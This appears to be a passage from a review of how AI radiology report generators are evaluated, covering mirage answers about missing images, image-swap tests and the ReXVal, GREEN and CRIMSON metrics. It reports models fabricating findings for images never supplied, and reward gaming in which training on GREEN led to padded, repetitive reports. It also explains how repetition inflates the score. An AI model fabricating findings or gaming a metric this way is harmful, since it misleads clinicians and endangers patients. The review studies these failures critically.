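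The more direct remedy is to give the model the earlier scan. MAIRA-2 receives the previous X-ray and its report where they exist. Bannur and colleagues also trained a version without them. When no earlier scan was available, that version still wrote comparisons in close to 75% of its reports, about the rate in the whole dataset. The version trained with earlier scans wrote significantly fewer comparisons when those scans were withheld, apparently because it had learned that comparisons depend on having an earlier scan.

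Side views showed the same pattern. A version of the model trained without them mentioned a side view in roughly 36% of reports, about as often as the radiologists did. With side views in training, the rate of invented mentions fell to 5.1%.

Even when a model is given an earlier scan, it may not compare it with the current one. Bannur and colleagues suspect that MAIRA-2 relies partly on shortcuts in the text it receives. For example, it could copy a finding from the earlier report and call it unchanged without checking the current X-ray.

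Many systems still don't use earlier scans well. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* that conventional systems typically work from a single image and so lack what they need to make faithful comparisons. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *CPVB-RG* and add that systems that do use the earlier X-ray often fail to separate what has changed from anatomy that has stayed the same.

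### Describing an image that isn't there

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi and colleagues gave models no image at all. They mostly tested answers to questions, whereas the studies of invented earlier scans all concern written reports.

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays and skin lesions to licence plates and satellite pictures. Each assumes an image, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the model receives only the text. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. If it did neither, it counted as a mirage. (The judge didn't check whether the answer described anything, so a confident one-word answer counted too.)

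The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all among the leading models of late 2025. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%. The companies' own chat apps flagged the missing image more often, except when the prompt included the words "Number of attachments: 1".

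When GPT-5 was asked to interpret a chest X-ray that had not been provided, it wrote essentially the same report as Report C, with findings and an impression describing clear lungs, a normal heart and no pneumothorax. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked about a brain scan that was also missing, it described a large stroke on the left side.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. These diseases included heart attacks that need immediate treatment, melanoma and other cancers. The prompt may have encouraged such answers by stating that an image was attached and asking for a diagnosis, since people who ask for one often have something wrong. But a hospital's software might send a similar prompt if an upload failed.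 Nobody would see an error message, and a patient could receive a diagnosis based on an image that never arrived.

Later tests suggest the behaviour varies a good deal between models. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked several open models whether particular findings were present in chest X-rays. Without an image, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every time, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept answering and gave 64.3% of the correct answers it had given with the image.

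### Good scores without images

Some of those answers are correct because they can be inferred from the question's text. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images, and defined the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 456 (43.8%) right without images and 61.5% right with them, so its mirage score was about 71%. Each model's average score was between 70% and 80%, and scores were usually highest on the medical benchmarks.

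These ratios overstate the problem because they don't subtract lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random gets half right, and if it would get 70% right with the images, its mirage score is already 71%. But luck doesn't explain everything, since GPT-5.1's 43.8% is far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

GPT-5.1 also did worse on most kinds of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model uses some cues when it acts as if it sees an image that it doesn't use when told to guess. Researchers usually check for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess the answers. If the inference is right, this check will miss many of them.

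A text-only model can score well using those cues. ReXVQA is a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-and-text model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written, while the radiologists had no such practice. The result discredits the benchmark, at least as a test of reading X-rays.

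Asadi and colleagues propose a fix called B-Clean. They test every model without images, discard each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then compare the models with images on the remaining questions. On MicroVQA this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Cleaning three benchmarks this way changed the models' ranking on two of them.

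B-Clean also removes questions that a model answered correctly by guessing. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, even if the text contained no clues. On the questions that remain, the models' assumptions also led to wrong answers, which may be why 15.4% is below the rate for blind guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and the accuracies it produces don't measure how well a model interprets images.

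Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that, so removing clues from the questions would not prevent it. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models, and these could often distinguish answers that barely changed when the image was removed from answers that the model declined to give without it. The separation was clearest on a radiology benchmark whose questions contain few clues. This fits their proposal but doesn't establish it, because a model that gives the same answer without the image may still have used the image when it was there.

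### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

Removing an image is a crude test, because a model may have a default answer for inputs that make no sense. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three image-and-text models that otherwise used the X-rays gave only "no" answers. Their accuracy then depended only on how often "no" was correct. The main test in their June 2026 study therefore replaces the X-ray with a real one from another patient and leaves the question unchanged.

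Suppose the question is whether the invented 75-year-old has a pneumothorax, and the model correctly says yes. In a *same-label swap*, the new X-ray comes from another patient with a pneumothorax, and the answer should stay the same. In an *opposite-label swap*, it comes from a patient without one, and the answer should change to no. Using only questions that the model first answered correctly, Lotfinia and colleagues compute three measures:

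- The *unrelated-image answer rate* is the percentage of answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The *opposite-label flip rate* is the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The *swap specificity premium* is the flip rate minus the percentage of answers that change after a same-label swap.

The test used 1,150 correct answers from Qwen3-VL-32B. The model changed 48.4% of them when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, and 25.7% when the new image had the same label. Its premium is the difference, 22.7 percentage points. A perfect reader with perfect labels would score 100. A model that ignores the image would score 0, as would one that changes its answers at random, because both change their answers equally often after either kind of swap.

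Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The swaps used the 1,852 questions that asked whether a finding was present. The other 696 asked whether a sentence correctly described the X-ray. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question, as controls. Another was a simple classifier that received only the image.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed, same-label swap | Changed, opposite-label swap | Premium | Category |
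|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 72.2%* | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9** | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 | ignores image |
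| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 | ignores image |

\* This figure covers only the 1,852 questions about findings.
\** This figure covers only the questions the model answered after both swaps, so it differs slightly from the gap between the columns.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The systems fell into the same categories on a second collection of X-rays. Even the systems that use the image left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the finding had disappeared or newly appeared. The labels, which come from radiologists' reports, may account for some of this, but the premiums are far from 100.

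The text-only MedGemma was more accurate overall than two systems that had the X-ray. It answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, which helped it score 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present. Gemma-4-26B scored lower on that block. For the questions that need the image, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so a constant answer scores 50%. Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4% and the text-only model scored 53.0%. This ten-point gap is a better measure of the X-ray's contribution than the overall accuracy of 68.8%.

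All these questions name the finding, whereas a model writing a report has to select what to mention, so the results don't measure how many sentences in a typical draft are ungrounded. But the same test could be run on drafts. Suppose the model behind Report A received an X-ray from another 75-year-old, with healthy lungs and a normal skeleton. If it still reported a tension pneumothorax, its correct finding in the first patient would look like luck. If it still reported a cervical rib, that would suggest it tends to report one whatever the scan shows, rather than that it misread a shadow in the first patient's X-ray. Report C would be the same for every patient. That is a low standard, but Corbière and colleagues found that some models that write CT reports do worse than a fixed normal template.

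### Covering the evidence, and asking radiologists

A changed answer after a swap shows that the model used something in the image, but not necessarily the finding. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube, for example, and a model could react to the tube. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also used a black rectangle to cover the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, compared with 15.3% when a rectangle of the same size was placed elsewhere, usually in the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. The corresponding figures were 29.8% and 9.6% for Gemma-4-26B, and 17.5% and 13.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The marked region mattered more for all three models, though only slightly for Qwen3-VL-32B.

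The other answers may still have had some basis in the image. Two radiologists read some of the same covered X-rays and changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. One of them judged that only half of the marked boxes covered the main location of the finding, so enough evidence often remained outside the box.

A model's confidence doesn't show which answers depend on the marked region, so a clinician who trusted only the most confident answers would not be selecting the best-grounded ones. Qwen3-VL-32B was 82.3% confident on average in correct answers that changed when the region was covered, and 93.5% in those that didn't, probably because less certain answers were easier to change.

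The two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a set of 200 uncovered X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that use the image found about as many of the real abnormalities as the radiologists, but more often reported abnormalities that weren't there.

Another 80 X-rays, chosen for a range of difficulty, all contained the finding. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8% on them. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it answers yes to every question.

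## ReXVal and GREEN: counting the errors that matter clinically

ReXVal is a public dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 chest X-ray reports and marked each as clinically significant or insignificant. GREEN is an automated metric that sorts errors into the same categories and lowers the score only for significant ones. Under GREEN, Report A (three harmless fabricated findings) scores higher than Report B (a missed tension pneumothorax), whereas the order was the opposite when all errors counted equally. Researchers also use GREEN to train report-writing models, which has exposed a weakness in its formula.

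### What the radiologists compared

For *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) drew 50 studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and used the impression of each report as the reference. They matched each reference with four candidate reports, which radiologists, not an AI model, had written about other X-rays. Each candidate was the report that scored highest against the reference on one of four automated metrics.

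For example, one reference report mentioned low lung volumes, crowded vessels and partly collapsed lung at both bases. The report selected using BERTScore included the low volumes and the collapse, while the one selected using RadGraph F1 included only the low volumes. When no report overlapped with the reference under RadGraph F1, the team used the most common report in the training set, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a short version of Report C.

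Yu and colleagues chose close matches because a random report would differ from the reference in so many ways that nobody could count separate errors. They acknowledge that the dataset may therefore not represent drafts that differ greatly from the reference.

The six radiologists saw each reference with its four candidates in random order, without knowing which metric had picked which. They compared text with text, as the metrics do, and counted errors in six categories:

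1. a false finding
2. an omitted finding
3. a finding in the wrong location or position
4. a finding with the wrong severity
5. a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't contain
6. an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

Each radiologist counted significant and insignificant errors separately in each category, giving twelve numbers for every candidate. This distinction follows RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme.

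### Four metrics and a combination

The four metrics compare reports in quite different ways.

*BLEU* and *BERTScore* measure how similar two texts are, and neither was designed for medicine. BLEU measures how many short runs of words (here, pairs) the texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into numbers that depend on its context, then measures how similar the two texts' numbers are, so a paraphrase can still score well.

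The program *CheXbert* gives a report 14 labels, 13 for common observations such as pneumothorax and one for "no finding". Researchers usually compare the labels of two reports with an F1 score. Yu and colleagues instead measured the similarity of the numbers the program computes internally for each report. *RadGraph F1* uses a program that turns a report into a graph of terms, such as "effusion" and "left", and the relations between them. The score averages two F1 scores, one for shared terms and one for shared relations.

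When Yu and colleagues first reported their results in 2022, all four metrics agreed moderately with the radiologists' average counts:

| Metric | Kendall's tau, all errors | Kendall's tau, significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

(The table again shows absolute values.) The differences are too small to rank the metrics. The team gave BERTScore's tau a 95% interval of 0.497 to 0.503, which is implausibly narrow for 50 studies. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) later computed the interval on the same data in *GREEN* and got 0.40 to 0.56. The order isn't stable either, since RadGraph F1 was the best single metric in the later version of the study that Tran and colleagues describe.

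The candidates also show which errors each metric misses. Reports picked by BLEU had 0.81 false findings on average, against 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph F1. This makes sense because a report can share most of its wording with the reference and still add a disease. Reports picked by CheXbert had about twice as many location errors as those picked by BLEU (0.23 against 0.11), probably because its labels don't record where a finding is.

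Yu and colleagues then combined metrics into *RadCliQ*, which predicts how many errors a radiologist would find. The first version used BLEU and RadGraph F1:

predicted errors = 1.642 - 0.559 × BLEU - 0.526 × RadGraph F1

Both scores are in standard deviations above or below the average. An average candidate is therefore predicted to have 1.64 errors, and one that is a standard deviation better on both metrics is predicted to have 0.56.

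The earlier version of RadCliQ left out BERTScore, despite its high tau, because it had failed a simpler test, which was to rank all five AI models tested above a program that picked reports at random. CheXbert similarity also failed, while BLEU and RadGraph F1 passed. The later version of RadCliQ nevertheless uses all four metrics.

The first version had a tau of 0.522 for all errors, even though the team had fitted the equation to the same 200 reports. The equation predicted that the best AI model of 2022 made only 5.5% fewer errors than the random program. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, a summary of the published study, calls the scoring systems "good but not great".

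RadCliQ doesn't solve the problem of Reports A and B. It predicts the total number of errors, so an invented cervical rib counts as much as a missed pneumothorax. Readers also can't tell from the score which errors a report contains.

### How far the radiologists agreed

Ostmeier and colleagues found that two radiologists' counts of significant errors in the same candidate report differed by 0.83 on average, a large difference given that the average candidate had 1.64 errors of any kind.

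Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, calculated agreement between radiologists separately for each error category, using the Pearson correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For significant errors, the average correlation between pairs of radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the category and on which metric had picked the candidates, with a mean of about 0.35. For insignificant errors, it ranged from -0.06 to 0.32, with a mean of about 0.14. Radiologists agreed most on significant false findings (0.47 on average) and significant omissions (0.43), and hardly at all on insignificant invented comparisons (-0.03).

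Agreement on the total number of errors was much higher, with Ostmeier and colleagues listing a tau of 0.81 between the experts. Elsewhere they mention ranges of 0.41 to 0.60 and 0.48 to 0.64, probably for the separate categories. The two results are compatible because radiologists only need to notice the same differences between two texts to agree on the total. If a candidate leaves out a trace of fluid and only one of two radiologists calls the omission significant, their totals are the same, but their significant and insignificant counts each differ by one. The separate counts are also mostly zero, since 1.64 errors are spread over twelve of them, so one disagreement can change a correlation substantially.

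A metric can therefore do well on total errors without distinguishing the ones that matter to a patient, because the total mostly measures how much two reports differ. Significant errors are closer to what a hospital cares about, but they are harder to use as a target because the experts disagree about them. The dataset also doesn't record why a radiologist considered an error significant, so nobody can check whether a metric's scores reflect the same reasons. Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with ReXVal can't by itself show that a metric is clinically reliable. Averaging over six radiologists helps by cancelling out some of their individual quirks, but the average still doesn't reflect a shared standard of significance.

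### How GREEN works

Like RadFact, GREEN uses an LLM judge. Ostmeier and colleagues first assembled 100,000 pairs of reports from six public chest X-ray collections. They made the candidates in five ways:

- pairing reports at random
- deleting and shuffling sentences
- having a trained model write a draft
- finding the closest report by BERTScore
- changing the presence, size, severity or location of findings

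GPT-4 then compared each pair. It listed the matched findings and sorted the errors into ReXVal's six categories, with separate lists for significant and insignificant errors.

GPT-4 would have been awkward to use as the metric because hospitals can't freely send patient data to a commercial service, so the team trained an open model with about 7 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4's answers. Hospitals can run this model on their own computers, and it takes roughly one to four seconds per report.

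The score comes from two of the judge's counts:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If nothing matches, the score is 0. Insignificant errors appear in the judge's output but have no effect on the score.

GREEN distinguishes a finding from its negation more clearly than metrics that compare words. If the reference is "pleural effusion present", BLEU gives both "pleural effusion is present" and "pleural effusion not present" a score of 0.75. BERTScore gives them 0.85 and 0.75, and GREEN gives them 1 and 0. GREEN also lists the reasons for its score, so a developer can see, for example, that a model repeatedly reports small right pleural effusions that aren't there.

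The difficult step is deciding which errors are significant, and the judge's instructions don't define "significant". In one of GPT-4's published answers, the reference places faint infiltrates (hazy patches in the lung) in the "upper middle right field" and the candidate places them in the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 counted this as a significant error, although the change may not affect treatment. It also found three matches, so the score was 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Two of the matches reported normal findings, including "No other notable findings".

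The instructions also contain a contradiction. They tell the judge to "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports", but a fabricated or omitted finding appears in only one. The judge evidently lists such errors anyway, since they appear in GREEN's published summaries.

### How well GREEN matches radiologists

On ReXVal, GREEN had a tau of 0.63 with the radiologists' total error counts (95% interval 0.56 to 0.69), higher than RadGraph F1 at 0.57 but nearly the same as RadCliQ at 0.61. This comparison puts GREEN at a disadvantage because the totals include insignificant errors, which GREEN is designed to exclude. When Ostmeier and colleagues instead added up all the errors the judge had listed, tau rose to 0.79, close to the 0.81 between experts. The judge seems to be good at finding differences between reports, but this result doesn't test how well it identifies the ones that matter.

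GREEN does less well when only significant errors are compared. Its count differed from an individual radiologist's by 1.02 on average, compared with 0.83 between two radiologists. Ostmeier and colleagues consider this within the range of human disagreement. That may be fair, but an average difference of about one error makes the score for any single report unreliable.

They also tested GREEN against radiologists' preferences, which is closer to the practical question of which draft is better. Two radiologists looked at 100 X-rays, each with two AI drafts, and chose the draft they preferred. After removing the cases where the two disagreed, the team checked how often each method picked the same draft:

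| Method | Agreement with radiologists | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN formula, GPT-4 as judge | 68% | 55–79% |
| GREEN | 62% | 49–75% |
| Fewest errors of any kind, counted by GREEN's judge | 57% | 43–70% |
| Asking GPT-4 which draft is better | 23% | 13–36% |

GREEN's interval just includes 50%, the rate expected by chance. It also overlaps heavily with the interval for counting all errors, so this test doesn't show that leaving out insignificant errors helps. GPT-4's 23% looks worse than chance, probably because GPT-4 could call the drafts equal, which would never match a radiologist's choice.

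GREEN works poorly on other kinds of scan without more training. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with about nine significant errors each, its count of those errors was off by 5.3 on average. Training it on reports from several types of scan reduced this to 3.1.

### Scoring the three drafts with GREEN

Report A has three matched findings and three invented ones: a worn spine, a tortuous aorta and a cervical rib. If the judge considers the invented findings insignificant, they don't lower the score. Report B has two matched findings and one significant error, the missed tension pneumothorax. Report C, the normal template, matches none of the abnormal findings.

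The last row of the table adds the four shared normal statements from the RadFact example.

| Measure | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, every error equal (abnormal findings only) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| GREEN (abnormal findings only) | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0 |
| GREEN with four normal statements | 7/7 = 1.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

GREEN correctly ranks A first, but the result depends on how many of A's invented findings the judge classes as significant. If it counted one, A would score 3/4 = 0.75, still ahead of B. If it counted two, A would score 3/5 = 0.60 and fall behind. The cervical rib might be significant if the doctor ordered the X-ray because of a numb hand, but the judge receives only the two reports, which may not state the reason.

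GREEN also gives all significant errors equal weight. If Report B had included the tension pneumothorax and left out the moderate effusion, it would still have scored 0.67, even though that omission is much less urgent. Distinguishing the two omissions requires more than two levels of severity, which later metrics introduce.

Another problem, shown in the last row, is that normal statements count as matches and so dilute the effect of serious errors. With twenty shared normal statements instead of four, Report B would score 22/23 = 0.96 and Report C 20/22 = 0.91.

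### Lower agreement on drafts by AI models

ReXVal's candidates are human reports that resemble the reference, so they poorly represent what AI models write. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set built from AI output. It has three drafts for each of 208 studies from three public collections. The drafts come from MAIRA-2, CheXagent and a model trained by the CheXpert Plus team. Of the studies, 148 test the findings section and 60 test the impression. Radiologists marked errors in ReXVal's six categories and a seventh for unreadable or ungrammatical text.

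Agreement was far lower than on ReXVal. In the table below, a positive tau means reports with higher scores tend to have fewer errors.

| Metric | ReXVal, all errors | RadEval, significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | -0.03 |
| CheXbert | – | -0.07 |

The ReXVal column comes from Ostmeier and colleagues and the other from Xu and colleagues. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.63 would mean that the metric and the radiologists put about four in five pairs of reports in the same order. A tau of 0.18 would mean about six in ten, which is not much better than guessing. The results for RadGraph F1, BERTScore and BLEU are indistinguishable from zero. CheXbert's is slightly negative, by a statistically significant amount, so drafts with higher CheXbert scores tended to have a larger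 number of clinically significant errors.

Part of the drop comes from differences in the data. The RadEval set has over 450 significant errors in 624 drafts, or less than one per draft on average, so many drafts have the same count and can't be ranked against each other. ReXVal's counts are averages over six radiologists, which makes them steadier than a single radiologist's. Only one of the two columns includes insignificant errors. But the drop also suggests that ReXVal made the metrics look better than they are, since RadCliQ was fitted to ReXVal and GREEN borrows its categories.

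GREEN did only slightly better when drafts were compared within the same study, which removes differences between easy and hard cases. Its tau was 0.20, compared with 0.16 for BERTScore and 0.15 for BLEU. No metric tracked clinically insignificant errors.

The metrics' performance depended on the type of error. CheXbert, the worst metric overall, had a tau of 0.50 for significant omissions, compared with 0.25 for GREEN. SRR-BERT, a similar program with 55 labels instead of 14, did about as well, at 0.51. No metric had a tau clearly above zero for false findings, where GREEN's was the highest at 0.08, or for invented comparisons with earlier scans, where BERTScore's was the highest at 0.15. So on this set, automated metrics could help find drafts that leave things out, but a good score was almost no evidence that a draft was free of fabricated findings.

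GREEN has the highest overall tau, 0.18, and Xu and colleagues call it the most reliable single metric for significant errors. That tau is still too low for deciding whether a particular draft is safe to use.

### GREEN as a training reward

An automatic metric can also help train a model, because using it to compare drafts costs far less than paying radiologists to do so. Hein, Chen and colleagues tried this with CheXagent in *CheXalign* (2024). For each of 80,000 X-rays, they had the model write four drafts and used GREEN to score them against the radiologist's report. They labeled the highest-scoring draft as preferred and the lowest-scoring draft as rejected. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, the method Banerjee and colleagues used, and with four related methods.

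Training made the model's reports longer. They averaged 55.8 words before training, close to the radiologists' 58.4. In the DPO version with the best GREEN score, they averaged 140.2 words, 2.51 times the original length. The other four methods lengthened reports by 13% to 100%. Most of the extra text repeated or paraphrased what the report had already stated.

Repeating a matched finding can raise a report's GREEN score. The score is M / (M + S), where M is the number of matched findings and S is the number of significant errors. The judge's instructions include no rule to ignore repetition, so it may count the same finding twice. The score would then be (M + 1) / (M + 1 + S), which is higher whenever S is above zero.

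Report B has two matches and one significant error. If it stated both findings twice and the judge counted each repeat, its score would rise from 2/3 = 0.67 to 4/5 = 0.80. Stating them three times would raise it to 6/7 = 0.86. More repetition would bring the score close to 1, even though the report still omits the pneumothorax. Repetition only helps reports with significant errors, since a report with matches and no such errors already scores 1.

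A model can also pad its report with normal findings. "No rib fracture" counts as a match if the radiologist wrote it too, and probably doesn't lower the score if not. The same is true of any invented finding that the judge considers insignificant. Training on GREEN therefore encourages a model to mention a worn spine, as Report A does, in the report of every 75-year-old.

Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled version:

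LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(words in candidate / words in reference, 1)

LC-GREEN halves the score of a draft twice as long as the reference. They used it to choose among training settings, without rebuilding the training pairs, and the DPO version's reports shrank to an average of 68.7 words. But the correction applies only to drafts longer than the reference. Report B is shorter than its reference because it leaves out a finding, so it could probably mention the calcified aorta twice and score 3/4 = 0.75 with no length penalty.

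The training did seem to improve the reports in some ways. The average CheXbert F1, which was not used in training, rose from 47.9 to 51.4 for the DPO version. Training with BERTScore instead of GREEN raised it more, to 53.7, even though BERTScore is not designed for medical text. Hein and colleagues suspect that the model had over-optimised GREEN. But CheXbert's reliability is doubtful, given its result on the RadEval set, and a radiologist who reviewed three cases seemed to find the GREEN-trained reports better.

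Training on GREEN doesn't always produce bloated text. Reports from CheXagent-2, a newer model, averaged 46.8 words before training, shorter than the radiologists', and 60.9 words after. In one of the three reviewed cases, the trained version reported small effusions on both sides that the original had missed. It also described the heart as "stable", although the reference report made no comparison with an earlier scan.

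RadGraph F1 creates different incentives. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on it led to very short reports and improved only that metric. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes how strings of common medical keywords can score well on it without forming sentences.

Developers still rely on GREEN for CT reports. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) trains a CT model to prefer the drafts with the highest GREEN scores. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) uses the metric only for evaluation. Giving a model the output of a disease classifier produced 253 more matched findings over 3,039 cases, or about one more for every twelve reports. The paper describes this 1.43% increase as clinically meaningful. Whether it helps patients depends on how many of those matches are abnormalities rather than statements that something is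 normal, and the total doesn't separate the two.

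## CRIMSON: weighting each error by its consequence

GREEN lowers Report B's score by the same amount whether the missing finding is the tension pneumothorax or the moderate effusion. CRIMSON, an automated metric for chest X-ray reports that appeared in March 2026, gives the two omissions different weights. An LLM judge assigns each abnormal finding to one of four levels of urgency, considering the patient's age and the reason for the scan. CRIMSON's scores agree well with radiologists' judgement. But some metrics that only count errors agree about as well, so it is unclear how much the weights contribute to this agreement.

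### Earlier severity scales

*MediHall Score* is one of the first attempts to grade errors by severity. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced it together with Med-HallMark, a collection of 7,341 questions and report-writing tasks about medical images. Each sentence of a generated report gets a value:

- 1.0 if it is correct
- 0.8 for a minor error, such as naming the wrong type of scan
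- 0.6 for an error that a misleading question provoked
- 0.4 for a wrong size, shape, location or number
- 0.2 for a critical error, such as inventing a further abnormality in an abnormal image
- 0 for a catastrophic error, such as inventing an abnormality in a normal image

These levels depend on the kind of mistake and hardly at all on the finding. A cervical rib invented for a healthy patient scores 0, the same as an invented tension pneumothorax. The report's score is the average over its sentences. If each abnormality is one sentence, Report A has three correct sentences and three critical errors, so it scores (3 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.60. Report B scores a perfect 1.00. The scale lists omissions among the critical errors, but a missing sentence can't lower an average over the sentences that are there.

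Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, also rated severity by type of error. They defined 12 types and worked with physicians to label each as low, medium or high risk. Their metric, CREST, uses these labels to estimate the safety impact of a model's errors. They applied the framework to three models on 685 MIMIC-CXR cases. Such a scheme can distinguish the severity of a missed pneumothorax from that of a missed calcified aorta only if the two errors fall under different types.

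*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) rates individual errors instead. It prompts an LLM to list the line-by-line corrections that would turn a draft into the radiologist's report, and to rate each correction as not actionable (1 point), actionable but not urgent (2), urgent (3) or emergent (4). The report's score is the sum of these points, so lower is better. Report A needs three deletions, none of them actionable, and gets 3 points. Report B needs one emergent insertion and gets 4. Report A therefore scores better, but two more harmless fabrications would raise its score to 5, which is worse than Report B's.

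FineRadScore has no level for a difference that doesn't matter. When Huang and colleagues tested it on reports that GPT-4 had reworded without changing the meaning, the version using Claude 3 Opus still made an average of 3.5 corrections per report. It rated most of them as not actionable, but each correction adds at least a point, so a correct report in unfamiliar wording could score almost as badly as Report B. For the numerical scores, Huang and colleagues also treated invented comparisons with earlier scans as not actionable, which understates the harm that falsely calling a finding "unchanged" can do.

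### How CRIMSON turns two reports into a score

CRIMSON adapts the severity levels behind FineRadScore and adds a level with no weight. The judge, GPT-5.2 in the main version, receives the radiologist's report, the draft, the patient's age and the indication (the reason for the scan). It extracts only the abnormal findings from both reports. It then assigns each finding a level, following a guideline that CRIMSON's developers wrote with cardiothoracic (heart and lung) radiologists.

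| Level | Weight | Findings from the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | cervical rib |
| Expected or benign | 0 | calcified aorta, degenerative spine changes, tortuous aorta |

The last row depends on the patient's age. A calcified aorta is ordinary at 75, so mentioning or omitting it doesn't affect the draft's score. In a 30-year-old it would be unusual, and the judge could give it a higher level. The indication, which GREEN's judge doesn't receive, can matter too. If the patient has a numb hand, the cervical rib might count as actionable.

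Next, the judge matches findings between the two reports. It counts an abnormal finding as false if it appears only in the draft, and as missing if it appears only in the radiologist's report. When a finding appears in both, the judge checks for eight kinds of attribute error. These include errors of location, severity and measurement, as well as overinterpretation, such as when the draft diagnoses pneumonia but the radiologist described only a hazy patch.

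Some attribute errors have no practical effect, so CRIMSON's rules include measurement thresholds. Its developers cite the Fleischner Society's 2017 guidelines for lung nodules (small round spots) found by chance on CT. The guidelines usually require no routine follow-up for a single solid nodule smaller than 6 mm. They recommend another CT after 6 to 12 months for one of 6 to 8 mm, and advise doctors to consider a CT at three months, a PET scan or a biopsy for a larger one. If a draft describes a 7 mm nodule as 5 mm, the patient may never get the follow-up scan. Describing a 3 mm nodule as 5 mm is also a 2 mm error, but the follow-up recommendation stays the same.

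The score is then:

CRIMSON = (credit for matched findings - weight of false findings) / total weight of the abnormal findings in the reference

A matched finding with no attribute errors earns its full weight as credit. A missing finding earns nothing, but its weight stays in the denominator. In the running example the denominator is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, and the scores are:

- Report A: (1.0 + 0.5 - 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.83
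- Report B: 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33
- Report C: 0 / 1.5 = 0

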